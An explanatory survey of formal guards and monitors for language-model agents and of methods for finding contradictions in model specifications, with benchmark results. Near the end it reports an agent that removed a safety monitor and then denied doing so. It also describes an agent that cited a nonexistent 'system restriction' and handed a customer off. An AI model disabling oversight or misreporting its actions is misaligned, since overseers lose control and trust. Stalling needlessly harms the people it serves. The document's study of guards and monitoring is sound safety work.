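A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through tool calls, such as looking up a reservation, sending a payment or running a command. Developers can train the model to follow a written specification, but the model may still violate it, so some also place a guard between the model and its tools. The driving guard in the previous section enforced five numerical limits, but an airline's guard has to enforce a policy written in ordinary prose, which a person or a program must first translate into rules.

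Rule-based guards on language-model agents can fail in three ways. The rules can conflict with one another. They can be consistent but translate the policy incorrectly. Or they can correctly block an action but leave the agent stuck partway through a task.

### From a written policy to a decision

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move to business class on the same flights. The airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns such sentences into rules and enforces them.

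| Step | What happens | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Split the policy | The sentence becomes a separate clause | ordinary program |
| Extract a rule | The clause becomes "IF the cabin is basic economy, THEN block the tool that changes flights" | language model |
| Check the rule | The condition and the tool both exist, and the tool receives the reservation number that the condition needs | ordinary program |
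| Propose an action | The agent tries to call the tool for this reservation | language model |
| Collect the facts | An earlier lookup gave the cabin as basic economy | ordinary program |
| Decide | The guard blocks the call and returns the rule and its clause to the agent | ordinary program |

The first three steps happen once for each version of the policy, and the last three for every call. The decision itself takes microseconds.

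In this case the decision is wrong. Another clause lets basic economy passengers change their cabin if they keep their flights, but one tool changes both cabins and flights, and the rule blocks it. Every deterministic step worked as designed, but the language model had attached the clause behind the rule to too many actions.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns its rules from past actions labelled "allow" or "refuse" rather than translating a written policy. Because an agent's actions can include free text, a language model first converts each one into a typed description with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes a value from a fixed list, such as "public" or "confidential", or "unknown" if the model can't determine one. An ordinary program then applies the rules. If no rule covers the action, a fallback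 such as another language model can decide.

VEPA's guarantee therefore applies only after this conversion. VEPA always makes the same decision for the same description, but the description is a proxy for the action. If the language model describes an outside recipient as a colleague, a rule against sending confidential data outside the company will let the message through. VEPA also treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule that allows messages if the recipient "is not external" allows them when the recipient is unknown, unless the rule explicitly excludes that value.

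### Rules that conflict

In VEPA, two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible action meets the conditions of both:

d₁ ≠ d₂ and Scope(r₁) ∩ Scope(r₂) ≠ ∅

Here d₁ and d₂ are the decisions of rules r₁ and r₂, and a rule's scope is the set of all describable actions that meet its conditions. Consider two invented rules:

- Rule 1: IF the data is confidential AND the recipient is external, THEN refuse.
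- Rule 2: IF the action is sending an email AND a manager has authorised it, THEN allow.

An authorised email that sends a confidential contract to an outside lawyer falls within the scope of both rules. Overlap is simple to check because each rule only restricts fields to certain values. Two rules overlap if every field has at least one value that both accept. The verifier can therefore find the conflict before anyone sends such an email. It rejects the whole candidate policy and returns the email as a counterexample, which the language model uses to draft the next version. Cedar, by contrast, accepts both rules and gives the refusal precedence.

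A new rule can also cause a policy to wrongly decide cases it used to decide correctly, which Nguyen and colleagues call regression. VEPA keeps a record of the actions it decided correctly and runs every candidate policy on them again. For example, if the language model resolves the conflict above by limiting Rule 1 to unauthorised messages, the new policy may allow an authorised message that the old one correctly refused. The regression test detects this if a similar message is in the record.

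VEPA never accepts a conflict but allows some regression. It gives each candidate policy a score from 0 to 1 for repairing recent mistakes and another for preserving correct decisions, then picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate that scores 0.9 and 0.8 would beat one that scores 0.7 and 1.0, even though the second preserves every correct decision. In a test that combined three benchmarks, updates made 3.8% of VEPA's previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, a guard that stores its lessons as ordinary text.

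A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough labelled actions support it. It needs 13 if none contradicts it, and about 32 if one does. This threshold is low: under VEPA's statistical model, a rule with 13 supporting actions and no contradictions has only about an even chance of having an error rate below 5%. Reaching 95% confidence would take 58 such actions. The language model may also have seen some of the supporting actions when it wrote the rule, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

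Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed dangers and needless refusals. On two of the benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.81 and 0.76, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative. These scores cover only the actions to which VEPA's rules applied, about 80% to 89% of the total by the end. VEPA also did best when a language model handled the rest. Removing the verifier, which checks the rules, lowered the score by 0.13, more than removing any other part.

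NOMOS checks less for interactions between rules. It makes sure that no single rule blocks every tool that could satisfy its own condition, but two rules can still block each other. For example, one rule might forbid looking up an order until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, while another forbids confirming the identity until the agent has looked up the order. Each rule passes NOMOS's check, but together they prevent the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues built a file with two such rules, and it loaded without a warning. Lockheed's CHECK searched for loops between rules in 1985, so detecting this problem should be feasible.

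NOMOS looks for pairs of rules that require incompatible facts, such as one rule that requires an order to be pending and another that requires it to be delivered before the same tool can run. When the guard loads such a pair, it detaches both rules from the tool, so the agent can keep working but without either protection.

### Proving what the rules do over many steps

A series of actions can cause harm even when a guard would approve each one separately. Suppose an agent uploads a status report to an outside website every day. One day it copies a confidential inventory into the report and then runs the usual upload. Copying a file within the computer is normally fine, and so is uploading the report.

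*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) labels every file as public, internal, sensitive or secret. When the agent copies a sensitive file, the copy becomes sensitive too, so Tether can block an upload that it allowed before the copy. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. An ordinary program translates these calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Tether makes the command's changes permanent only if the policy permits every action.

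The policy has 24 rules and uses deny overrides to settle conflicts between them, but this doesn't show that the rules together achieve what their authors wanted. The team therefore wrote seven invariants, properties that must hold throughout any permitted run, and proved them in Lean. One invariant is that secret data never reaches the agent. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted data.

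The proof of the first invariant works one step at a time. Let t be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. When the agent reads a file with label f, its own label becomes

t′ = max(t, f)

The policy blocks the agent from reading anything labelled above "sensitive", so a read cannot raise the agent's own label, t, above that level. Data that arrives over the network is subject to the same limit, and no other action raises t. If the agent starts without secret data, t therefore stays at or below "sensitive" after any number of permitted steps. This is a stronger guarantee than a search that stops after a fixed number of steps can give. A language model writes the proofs, but Lean checks them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

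Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some with a harmful side task. They compared it with the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added.

| Test | Guard | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
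| MonitoringBenchHonest | Language-model monitor | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Monitor with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Language-model monitor | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Monitor with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs where it could trace and model every action. The team also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on new tasks. On LinuxArena, the monitor with the policy blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether and missed only two harmful ones.

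Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, which a user might well want to know about. Another 17 came from reading sensitive files, for example when a command searched a whole folder. Tether can detect that a program opened a file but not whether the program used the contents, so it assumes the program did. Like VEPA's guarantee, Tether's proofs don't cover the step that translates an action into the guard's own terms. But Tether's translator is an ordinary program designed to overestimate where data may have gone, so its mistakes should cause needless blocks more often than missed dangers.

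### Consistent rules that mistranslate the policy

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies translation into formal language as the bottleneck. Language models usually produce valid formal statements, but these often mean something different from the original. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A verifier can then prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended. The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. Models have also improved quickly, so the benchmark figures may already be out of date.

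For NOMOS, Yu and colleagues ran a language model five times on an airline's policy and five times on a retailer's, which produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. The static checks repaired or rejected 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail ones.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that could satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
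| The condition needs information that the tool doesn't receive | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The first defect came from a sensible instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got anywhere. The repair is a subtraction of sets:

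blocked tools = tools named by the rule − tools that can satisfy its condition

The same mistake can appear in several of the five runs, so these counts don't give the share of distinct rules that were wrong. After merging duplicates and dropping candidates that appeared in too few runs, NOMOS kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate experiment with all checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

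With the surviving rules in place, the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because scoring a guard by its own rules would be circular. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. The airline agent completed 47.6% of its tasks with the NOMOS guard and 39.2% without it, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. With the hand-written rules as the guard, it completed 42.8%. With a language-model verifier, it completed 47.2%, but the conversations took 74% longer.

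Static checks can't detect whether a rule that runs correctly also matches the intended policy. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. NOMOS found the error by replaying old conversations that had ended successfully. The rule would have refused 47 of their 49 payment requests, and NOMOS flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls. This kind of replay is good at exposing rules that refuse nearly everything, but it can't expose rules that are too lenient, because they rarely refuse anything.

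The mistake about cabin changes also went undetected in another replay, because the hand-written rules contained the same misreading of the basic economy clause as NOMOS's rules. The hand-written rules refused all 228 airline calls that NOMOS's rules refused. Yu and colleagues discovered the mistake only when they had another language model review refusals against the full policy and checked its disagreements. They found four refusals of cabin changes that resulted from the misreading.

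Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, compare two translations automatically. MANTRA isn't a guard. It builds tests of whether agents follow a company's manual, and for each test it has a language model produce two things separately from the same passage. One is a list of checks, such as "the agent must look in the inventory before assigning someone to collect an item". The other is a model of the procedure, which describes when each tool may run and what it changes. An SMT solver then looks for two kinds of disagreement, among sequences of calls up to a fixed length:

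- a sequence that passes all the checks but breaks the model, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the model too strict
- a sequence that obeys the model but fails exactly one check, which suggests the reverse

This method resembles the comparison of two access policies at AWS, except that the solver compares whole sequences of actions instead of single requests. Suppose an employee needs a monitor, and the manual forbids buying a new one because one is in stock. If the checks omit this ban, the solver might return a sequence in which the agent looks in the inventory and then orders a monitor anyway. A language model tries to repair the disagreement, and a person steps in only if that fails. Anand and colleagues used the method to produce 285 tasks in six subject areas, some from manuals of more than 50 pages.

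MANTRA addresses mistranslation directly, but only where the two translations differ, so the solver misses the error if the language model misreads a sentence the same way twice. The basic economy clause shows that both versions can contain the same misreading even when a person writes one of them.

### Blocks that strand the agent

A correct refusal can still leave the customer without help. In one of NOMOS's test conversations, these rules applied, in simplified form:

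- Rule 1: IF the agent wants to change the booking database, THEN require the customer's confirmation.
- Rule 2: IF the agent has used a confirmation for one attempt, THEN require a new one for the next.

The customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, Rule 2 blocked the retry. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend Rule 2 because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. That is reasonable, but the guard's error message didn't lead this agent to ask for another confirmation.

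Blocking can also disrupt far more than one booking. In NOMOS's tests on a workplace chat service, one compiled rule was meant to stop the agent from sending things to recipients the user hadn't named. The rule looked for a field called "recipient", which several of the tools lacked, so it never took effect for those tools. NOMOS's check detected this and replaced the condition with a broader one that covered any target, such as a channel, a person or a link. This one repair reduced the runs in which a prohibited action succeeded from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Without any guard, the agent completed 90.5%.

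The repair worked as intended, but ordinary office work often involves things the agent finds by reading. If a user asks for a summary of an article that Bob posted without naming the link, the rule blocks the agent from opening it, because the guard's condition can't distinguish that link from a harmful one. A similar rule reduced task completion much less in banking, from 79.2% to 70.8%, because people usually name the person they want to pay or have paid that person before.

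The survey reports an even worse result from one study of customer-service agents. The guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then tried other unsafe ones. In most settings, they finished under 5% of their tasks without a violation or a mistake. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that nobody has replicated it yet.

VEPA and Tether leave the agent to recover from a refusal by itself. NOMOS does too, though it removes rules that would block a tool forever. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to prevent stranding by having the agent write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a diagram of steps with conditions on the branches, and a program called Dafny checks three things:

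1. Every call meets the tool's requirements, such as a valid reservation number.
2. The plan can't get stuck.
3. Every path through the plan follows the policy.

In their example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. But the policy also says that the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. In logic, this rule is:

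∀c ∃c′: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Before every cancellation c, a check c′ on the same reservation must have confirmed that no flight had been flown. The plan contains no such check, so Dafny rejects it before the agent acts on the reservation, and the language model has to revise it.

To show that the plan can't get stuck, Dafny proves that at least one branch is open at every step:

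K → (g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

K is everything the plan guarantees by the time it reaches the step, and each g is the condition on one branch. If the plan had one branch for "less than 24 hours" and another for "more than 24 hours", the proof would fail because neither branch would cover a reservation exactly 24 hours old. ONCOCIN's rule checker looked for the same kind of gap in 1982.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call as well. When it blocks one, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan for another route. He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared Soteria with no guard and with three existing guards, one of which used a language model as a judge. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did best with Soteria:

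| Test | Tasks completed with no guard | Completed without a violation: no guard | Best of three existing guards | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

In the retail test, the agent properly completed fewer tasks with any of the three existing guards than with no guard, as one would expect if blocks leave the agent unable to continue. Soteria did much better. In the third test, however, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guard, counting those in which it broke a rule.

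Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. The monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so this result shows that the monitor works but not whether the formulas match the policy. A language model drafted the formulas, and the team spent a few hours per test correcting them against each policy, clause by clause. The team still found more wrong and missing formulas when it audited the results.

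The proofs alone contribute less than the overall results might suggest. In the airline test, checking the plans raised the success rate from 44% to 46% for one model and left it at 32% for another. The monitor produced the largest gains, followed by ready-made sub-plans for common procedures. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed the checks, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Planning also makes tasks more expensive. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guard.

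All of this assumes that the tools behave as described. If a tool returns a result that its description rules out, the monitor aborts the task, because the proofs about the plan no longer apply. Whether stopping is safe depends on the stage of the task, as it does in a batch reactor. If the tool for booking a customer's new flight returns an unexpected result after the agent has cancelled the old one, stopping leaves the customer with no flight.

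## Contradictions in the written specifications of language models

A guard checks a language model's actions from outside, but developers also train the model itself to follow a written description of how it should behave, called a model specification or model spec. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI companies around the world have begun to publish these documents, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Unlike a conflict in one airline's guard, a conflict in a model spec can affect every product that uses the model.

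### What levels of authority settle

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy in the Spec, and every instruction the model receives, has a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority. It should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because users can't override the hard safety rules. But it should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks, because the request outranks the Spec's default against abuse.

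This ranking can't settle a conflict between two rules at the same level. OpenAI tries to resolve such conflicts in the text itself. For example, the section on lying mentions the rule about being warm, and allows politeness but not white lies that amount to flattery. This works for the conflicts OpenAI anticipates.

### VeriSpec

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, describe VeriSpec, a method that searches the text for the others. They applied it to the Spec of 18 August 2026:

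1. They marked every principle in the text. OpenAI had already labelled 279 places, and a coding agent added 126 labels, for a total of 405.
2. The agent turned each principle into a rule, still in English, with a level of authority, a condition and a required behaviour. Each rule also kept its context, such as examples and exceptions elsewhere in the Spec.
3. VeriSpec sorted the rules by topic and level into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
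4. A language model, Claude Opus 5, examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that the context didn't resolve the conflict.
5. Two people independently reviewed each report and discussed any they disagreed on.

The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, but only 27,589 of them are at the same level. Grouping by topic reduced the work further, to 160 requests to the model. These produced 13 distinct candidate conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed 5, a precision of 38.5%. The search cost $55.62, or about $11 per confirmed conflict.

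Formally, rules i and j are inconsistent if

∃s: Aᵢ = Aⱼ ∧ Pᵢ(s, C) ∧ Pⱼ(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s, C), Qⱼ(s, C))

Here, s is a possible situation, A is a rule's level of authority, P is its condition, Q is the behaviour it requires, and C is the combined context of both rules. UNSAT means that no response satisfies both requirements. VEPA's definition of a rule conflict is similar, but an ordinary program can check it. In VeriSpec, a language model judges whether the conditions overlap and whether a response could satisfy both rules, so VeriSpec's reports aren't proofs.

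Suppose a user pastes in some code with a missing bracket, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Two user-level rules apply, in simplified form:

- Rule 92bt: IF the task is to transform a text, THEN don't change anything the user or developer didn't ask to change.
- Rule e9ny: IF the model generates code for functional use, THEN the code should typically run without syntax errors.

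The code won't run if the model leaves the bracket out, but adding it changes something the user didn't ask the model to change. The model could explain the problem in a sentence after the code, but the Spec's guidance on transformations rules that out when the user wants only the output.

This is a real gap in the guidance, though the word "typically" makes the contradiction less strict than the formula suggests. The model could also use one of the comments the user requested to point out the missing bracket, so that the user would know why the code still wouldn't run.

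The reviewers confirmed four other conflicts:

| Level | First rule | Second rule | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Obey applicable local law | Tell the user about any content omitted for legal reasons | A law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it |
| User | State clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view | A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery |
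| User | Return only the transformed text when a program will read it | Point out false premises | A developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" |
| User | The model may be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image | Don't flatter the user | A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother |

The last conflict doesn't quite meet the definition. The first rule only permits politeness, so a response without flattery would satisfy both rules. Unlike a policy engine, a model can leave a permission unused. Without this case, the precision would be 4 in 13, or 31%.

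The case about the parent is still the most worrying of the five, because false reassurance could leave a child in danger. The others would mostly cause confusion or bad data.

Xie and colleagues also tried simpler methods with the same language model:

| Method | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole Spec to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Give the whole Spec to the model in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
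| Examine the text one section at a time | 10 | 1 |
| Examine the extracted rules one section at a time | 8 | 1 |
| Use VeriSpec's groups without requiring evidence for each report | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

Requiring evidence made by far the biggest difference, reducing false reports from 218 to 8. Most false reports came from overlooking an exception, an example or another part of the Spec that resolved the conflict. Working through one section at a time missed conflicts between rules in different sections, much as ONCOCIN's checker missed conflicts that depended on rules in another table.

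Nobody planted contradictions in the Spec, so the number VeriSpec missed is unknown. The count of candidates reached 13 only on the fifth and last run, so a sixth might have added more. VeriSpec also checks only pairs of rules, so it would miss three rules that are compatible in pairs but impossible to satisfy together. Finally, it assumes that the hierarchy gives the right answer between levels, but a higher rule can mask a lower one when the Spec's writers would have preferred the lower one, as the ban on reading relatives' records did for the resuscitation team.

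### After the October revision

OpenAI replaced the August text on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance and added defaults about supporting human agency and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

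In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. VeriSpec's definition therefore still fits the Spec, and rules at the same level can still conflict. But the five conflicts were confirmed only in the August text. Mowshowitz found many small wording changes, and a new exception in either of two conflicting passages could resolve their conflict. Removing style guidance probably would not have resolved the five conflicts, because none was at the guideline level, where OpenAI puts defaults about tone and style.

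The revision also moved OpenAI's principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. In August, if that principle conflicted with a user-level rule, the model was supposed to follow the principle. Now the two have equal authority, so the hierarchy can't settle the conflict and OpenAI has to specify in the text which one applies. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports that, according to Claude Opus, it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

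### Inferring contradictions from behaviour

A year before VeriSpec, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for problems in specifications by studying how models behave (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, 2025). They reasoned that an unclear specification gives inconsistent training signals, so models will resolve the same dilemma differently.

The team started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". It drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in each pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which the team identified about 300,000 as sufficiently varied. In one scenario, a user presenting to a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with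 no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement on a scenario is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. The team counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, D would be exactly 1.5 if six models scored 6 on one value, the other six scored 3, and all 12 agreed on the second value. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

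To connect disagreement with the specification, the team checked responses from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models acted as judges and decided by majority. These are the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type:

| Responses that clearly complied with the Spec | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
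| All five | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| None | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

If the Spec contradicts itself, no response can comply, so only the scenarios in the last row could involve a contradiction. They were nearly five times as common among scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as among random ones. But at least one response complied in about 95% of the strong-disagreement scenarios, so strong disagreement usually means that some models broke a rule they could have followed, or that the Spec allowed more than one response. Zhang and colleagues consider that latitude a problem too, because the Spec then doesn't distinguish a good response from a merely acceptable one.

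The team found conflicts when it read examples. The Spec's principle of assuming good intentions favours giving out information that might have a legitimate research use, while its safety rules favour withholding it.

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement can have other causes. Models differ in ability and training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Spec a given model was trained on. Seven of the 12 models came from other companies, so their disagreements are weaker evidence about OpenAI's text. Xie and colleagues add that a contradiction causes no disagreement if every model resolves it the same way. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that all of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although one of the Spec's principles is to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

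The way researchers ask about values can also distort the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that many had no firm preference between two values when they could answer "depends" or "equal preference". Forcing the models to choose hid this lack of preference. The objection applies less strongly to Zhang's study, where models wrote free responses and could take a middle position, but the scenarios were still written to make compromise hard.

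The judges were another source of error. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. One response gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as requested. One judge found no false statements in it, while another considered the omissions a failure of factual accuracy. The disagreement may reflect an ambiguity in the Spec, but it also means some responses counted as violations only because of how the judges interpreted the Spec.

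VeriSpec gives more direct evidence of contradictions than Zhang's method, because anyone can read the two passages and the situation in which they conflict. Zhang's method covers far more situations and can reveal vague rules as well as contradictory ones.

### Formal rules for a care robot

Xie and colleagues kept the Spec in English because they think that translating it into logic would lose distinctions such as the one between "may" and "must". Some researchers who work on robots do translate. They write SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the general form: when an event happens, and any stated condition holds, the agent must respond within a set time, unless an exception applies. Two of their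 rules are for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home:

- Rule R2: WHEN the smoke alarm sounds, THEN call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Rule R3: WHEN a person is on the floor, THEN call emergency support within 4 minutes, UNLESS the person doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds t minutes later. R2 requires a call by minute t + 2, but R3 forbids calls until minute 4. If t is less than 2, the robot can't obey both rules. A model checker finds this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs.

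Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The rules would then be consistent, because the robot could always wait for the ban to end and still call in time. But it could wait up to a minute to report a fire while someone was lying on the floor. Letting the smoke alarm cancel the ban immediately would be safer, but a consistency checker would accept either solution.

A second method translates the whole rule set into logic and runs a satisfiability checker on it. Besides conflicts, it can find rules that fail to prevent a listed harm and rules that stop the robot from doing its job. As with the airlock, people first have to list the harms. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports that the method found relevant problems in nine real-world case studies. Technical experts and other stakeholders wrote the rules for these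 cases together.

These methods depend on an accurate translation, and even "unless" is hard to translate. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Logicians often read "p unless q" as "p or q". Let p mean that the robot opens the curtains, q that the user is undressed, and r that the user is highly distressed. The rule could then become either of these formulas, which aren't equivalent:

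p ∨ q ∨ r

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r)

If the user is undressed but calm, the second formula requires the robot to open the curtains, although the rule is meant to keep them shut. If the user is both undressed and distressed, both formulas let the robot keep the curtains shut, although the rule requires it to open them. The solution is to treat the rule as a chain of exceptions in which the last one that applies determines the action.

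A correct formula can still leave out something important. The care robot treats assent as a proxy for respecting the person's autonomy, and its speech recognition reduces assent to yes or no. A person who is confused after a fall may say "no" without understanding the question. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into a form that standard solvers can process, cautions that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

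Translation is nevertheless practical for a home robot, because the robot has a limited number of sensors and actions. Translation would be much harder for a general chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

### Rules or judgement

Conflicts between rules are hard to eliminate, so a developer could write fewer rules and train the model to use judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Spec, which he describes as principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Judgement can work better than a rule like MYCIN's ban on tetracycline for young children, which a physician would break to save a child's life.

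OpenAI's revised Model Spec also gives judgement a larger role. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Better models make some rules unnecessary. The Spec once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations before giving an answer, but OpenAI says they now learn to do this in training.

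The revised Spec acknowledges that judgement also carries a risk, because a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants may override that person's choice. OpenAI's compromise is for the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, for example that they might regret sending an angry email, and then let the user decide.

The best argument for explicit rules, which OpenAI made in March 2026, is that people can inspect them. With a published rule, users can tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended, and evaluators have something to test. Intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off values, so if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide where the limits lay and the public would have nothing specific to debate. Testing is also necessary because training is unreliable. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin,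 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Replacing rules with values doesn't remove the conflicts, either. Honesty and care can still conflict when the parent asks for reassurance. But the model now resolves the conflict during the conversation, so researchers can't predict the result by checking the text. They would have to rely more on tests like Zhang's, in which judges often disagreed about what even a detailed specification required.

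This favours explicit rules where a mistake could be disastrous or where people need to predict what the model will do, and judgement for the many situations that rules don't cover. Both of OpenAI's documents combine rules and judgement in roughly this way.

Worked examples can help with the cases in between. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The situations VeriSpec found would be more useful examples. If OpenAI added the request to comment the broken code and the response it wants, models would have guidance for similar requests. The example would also become part of the context of both rules, so there would no longer be a conflict for VeriSpec to report.
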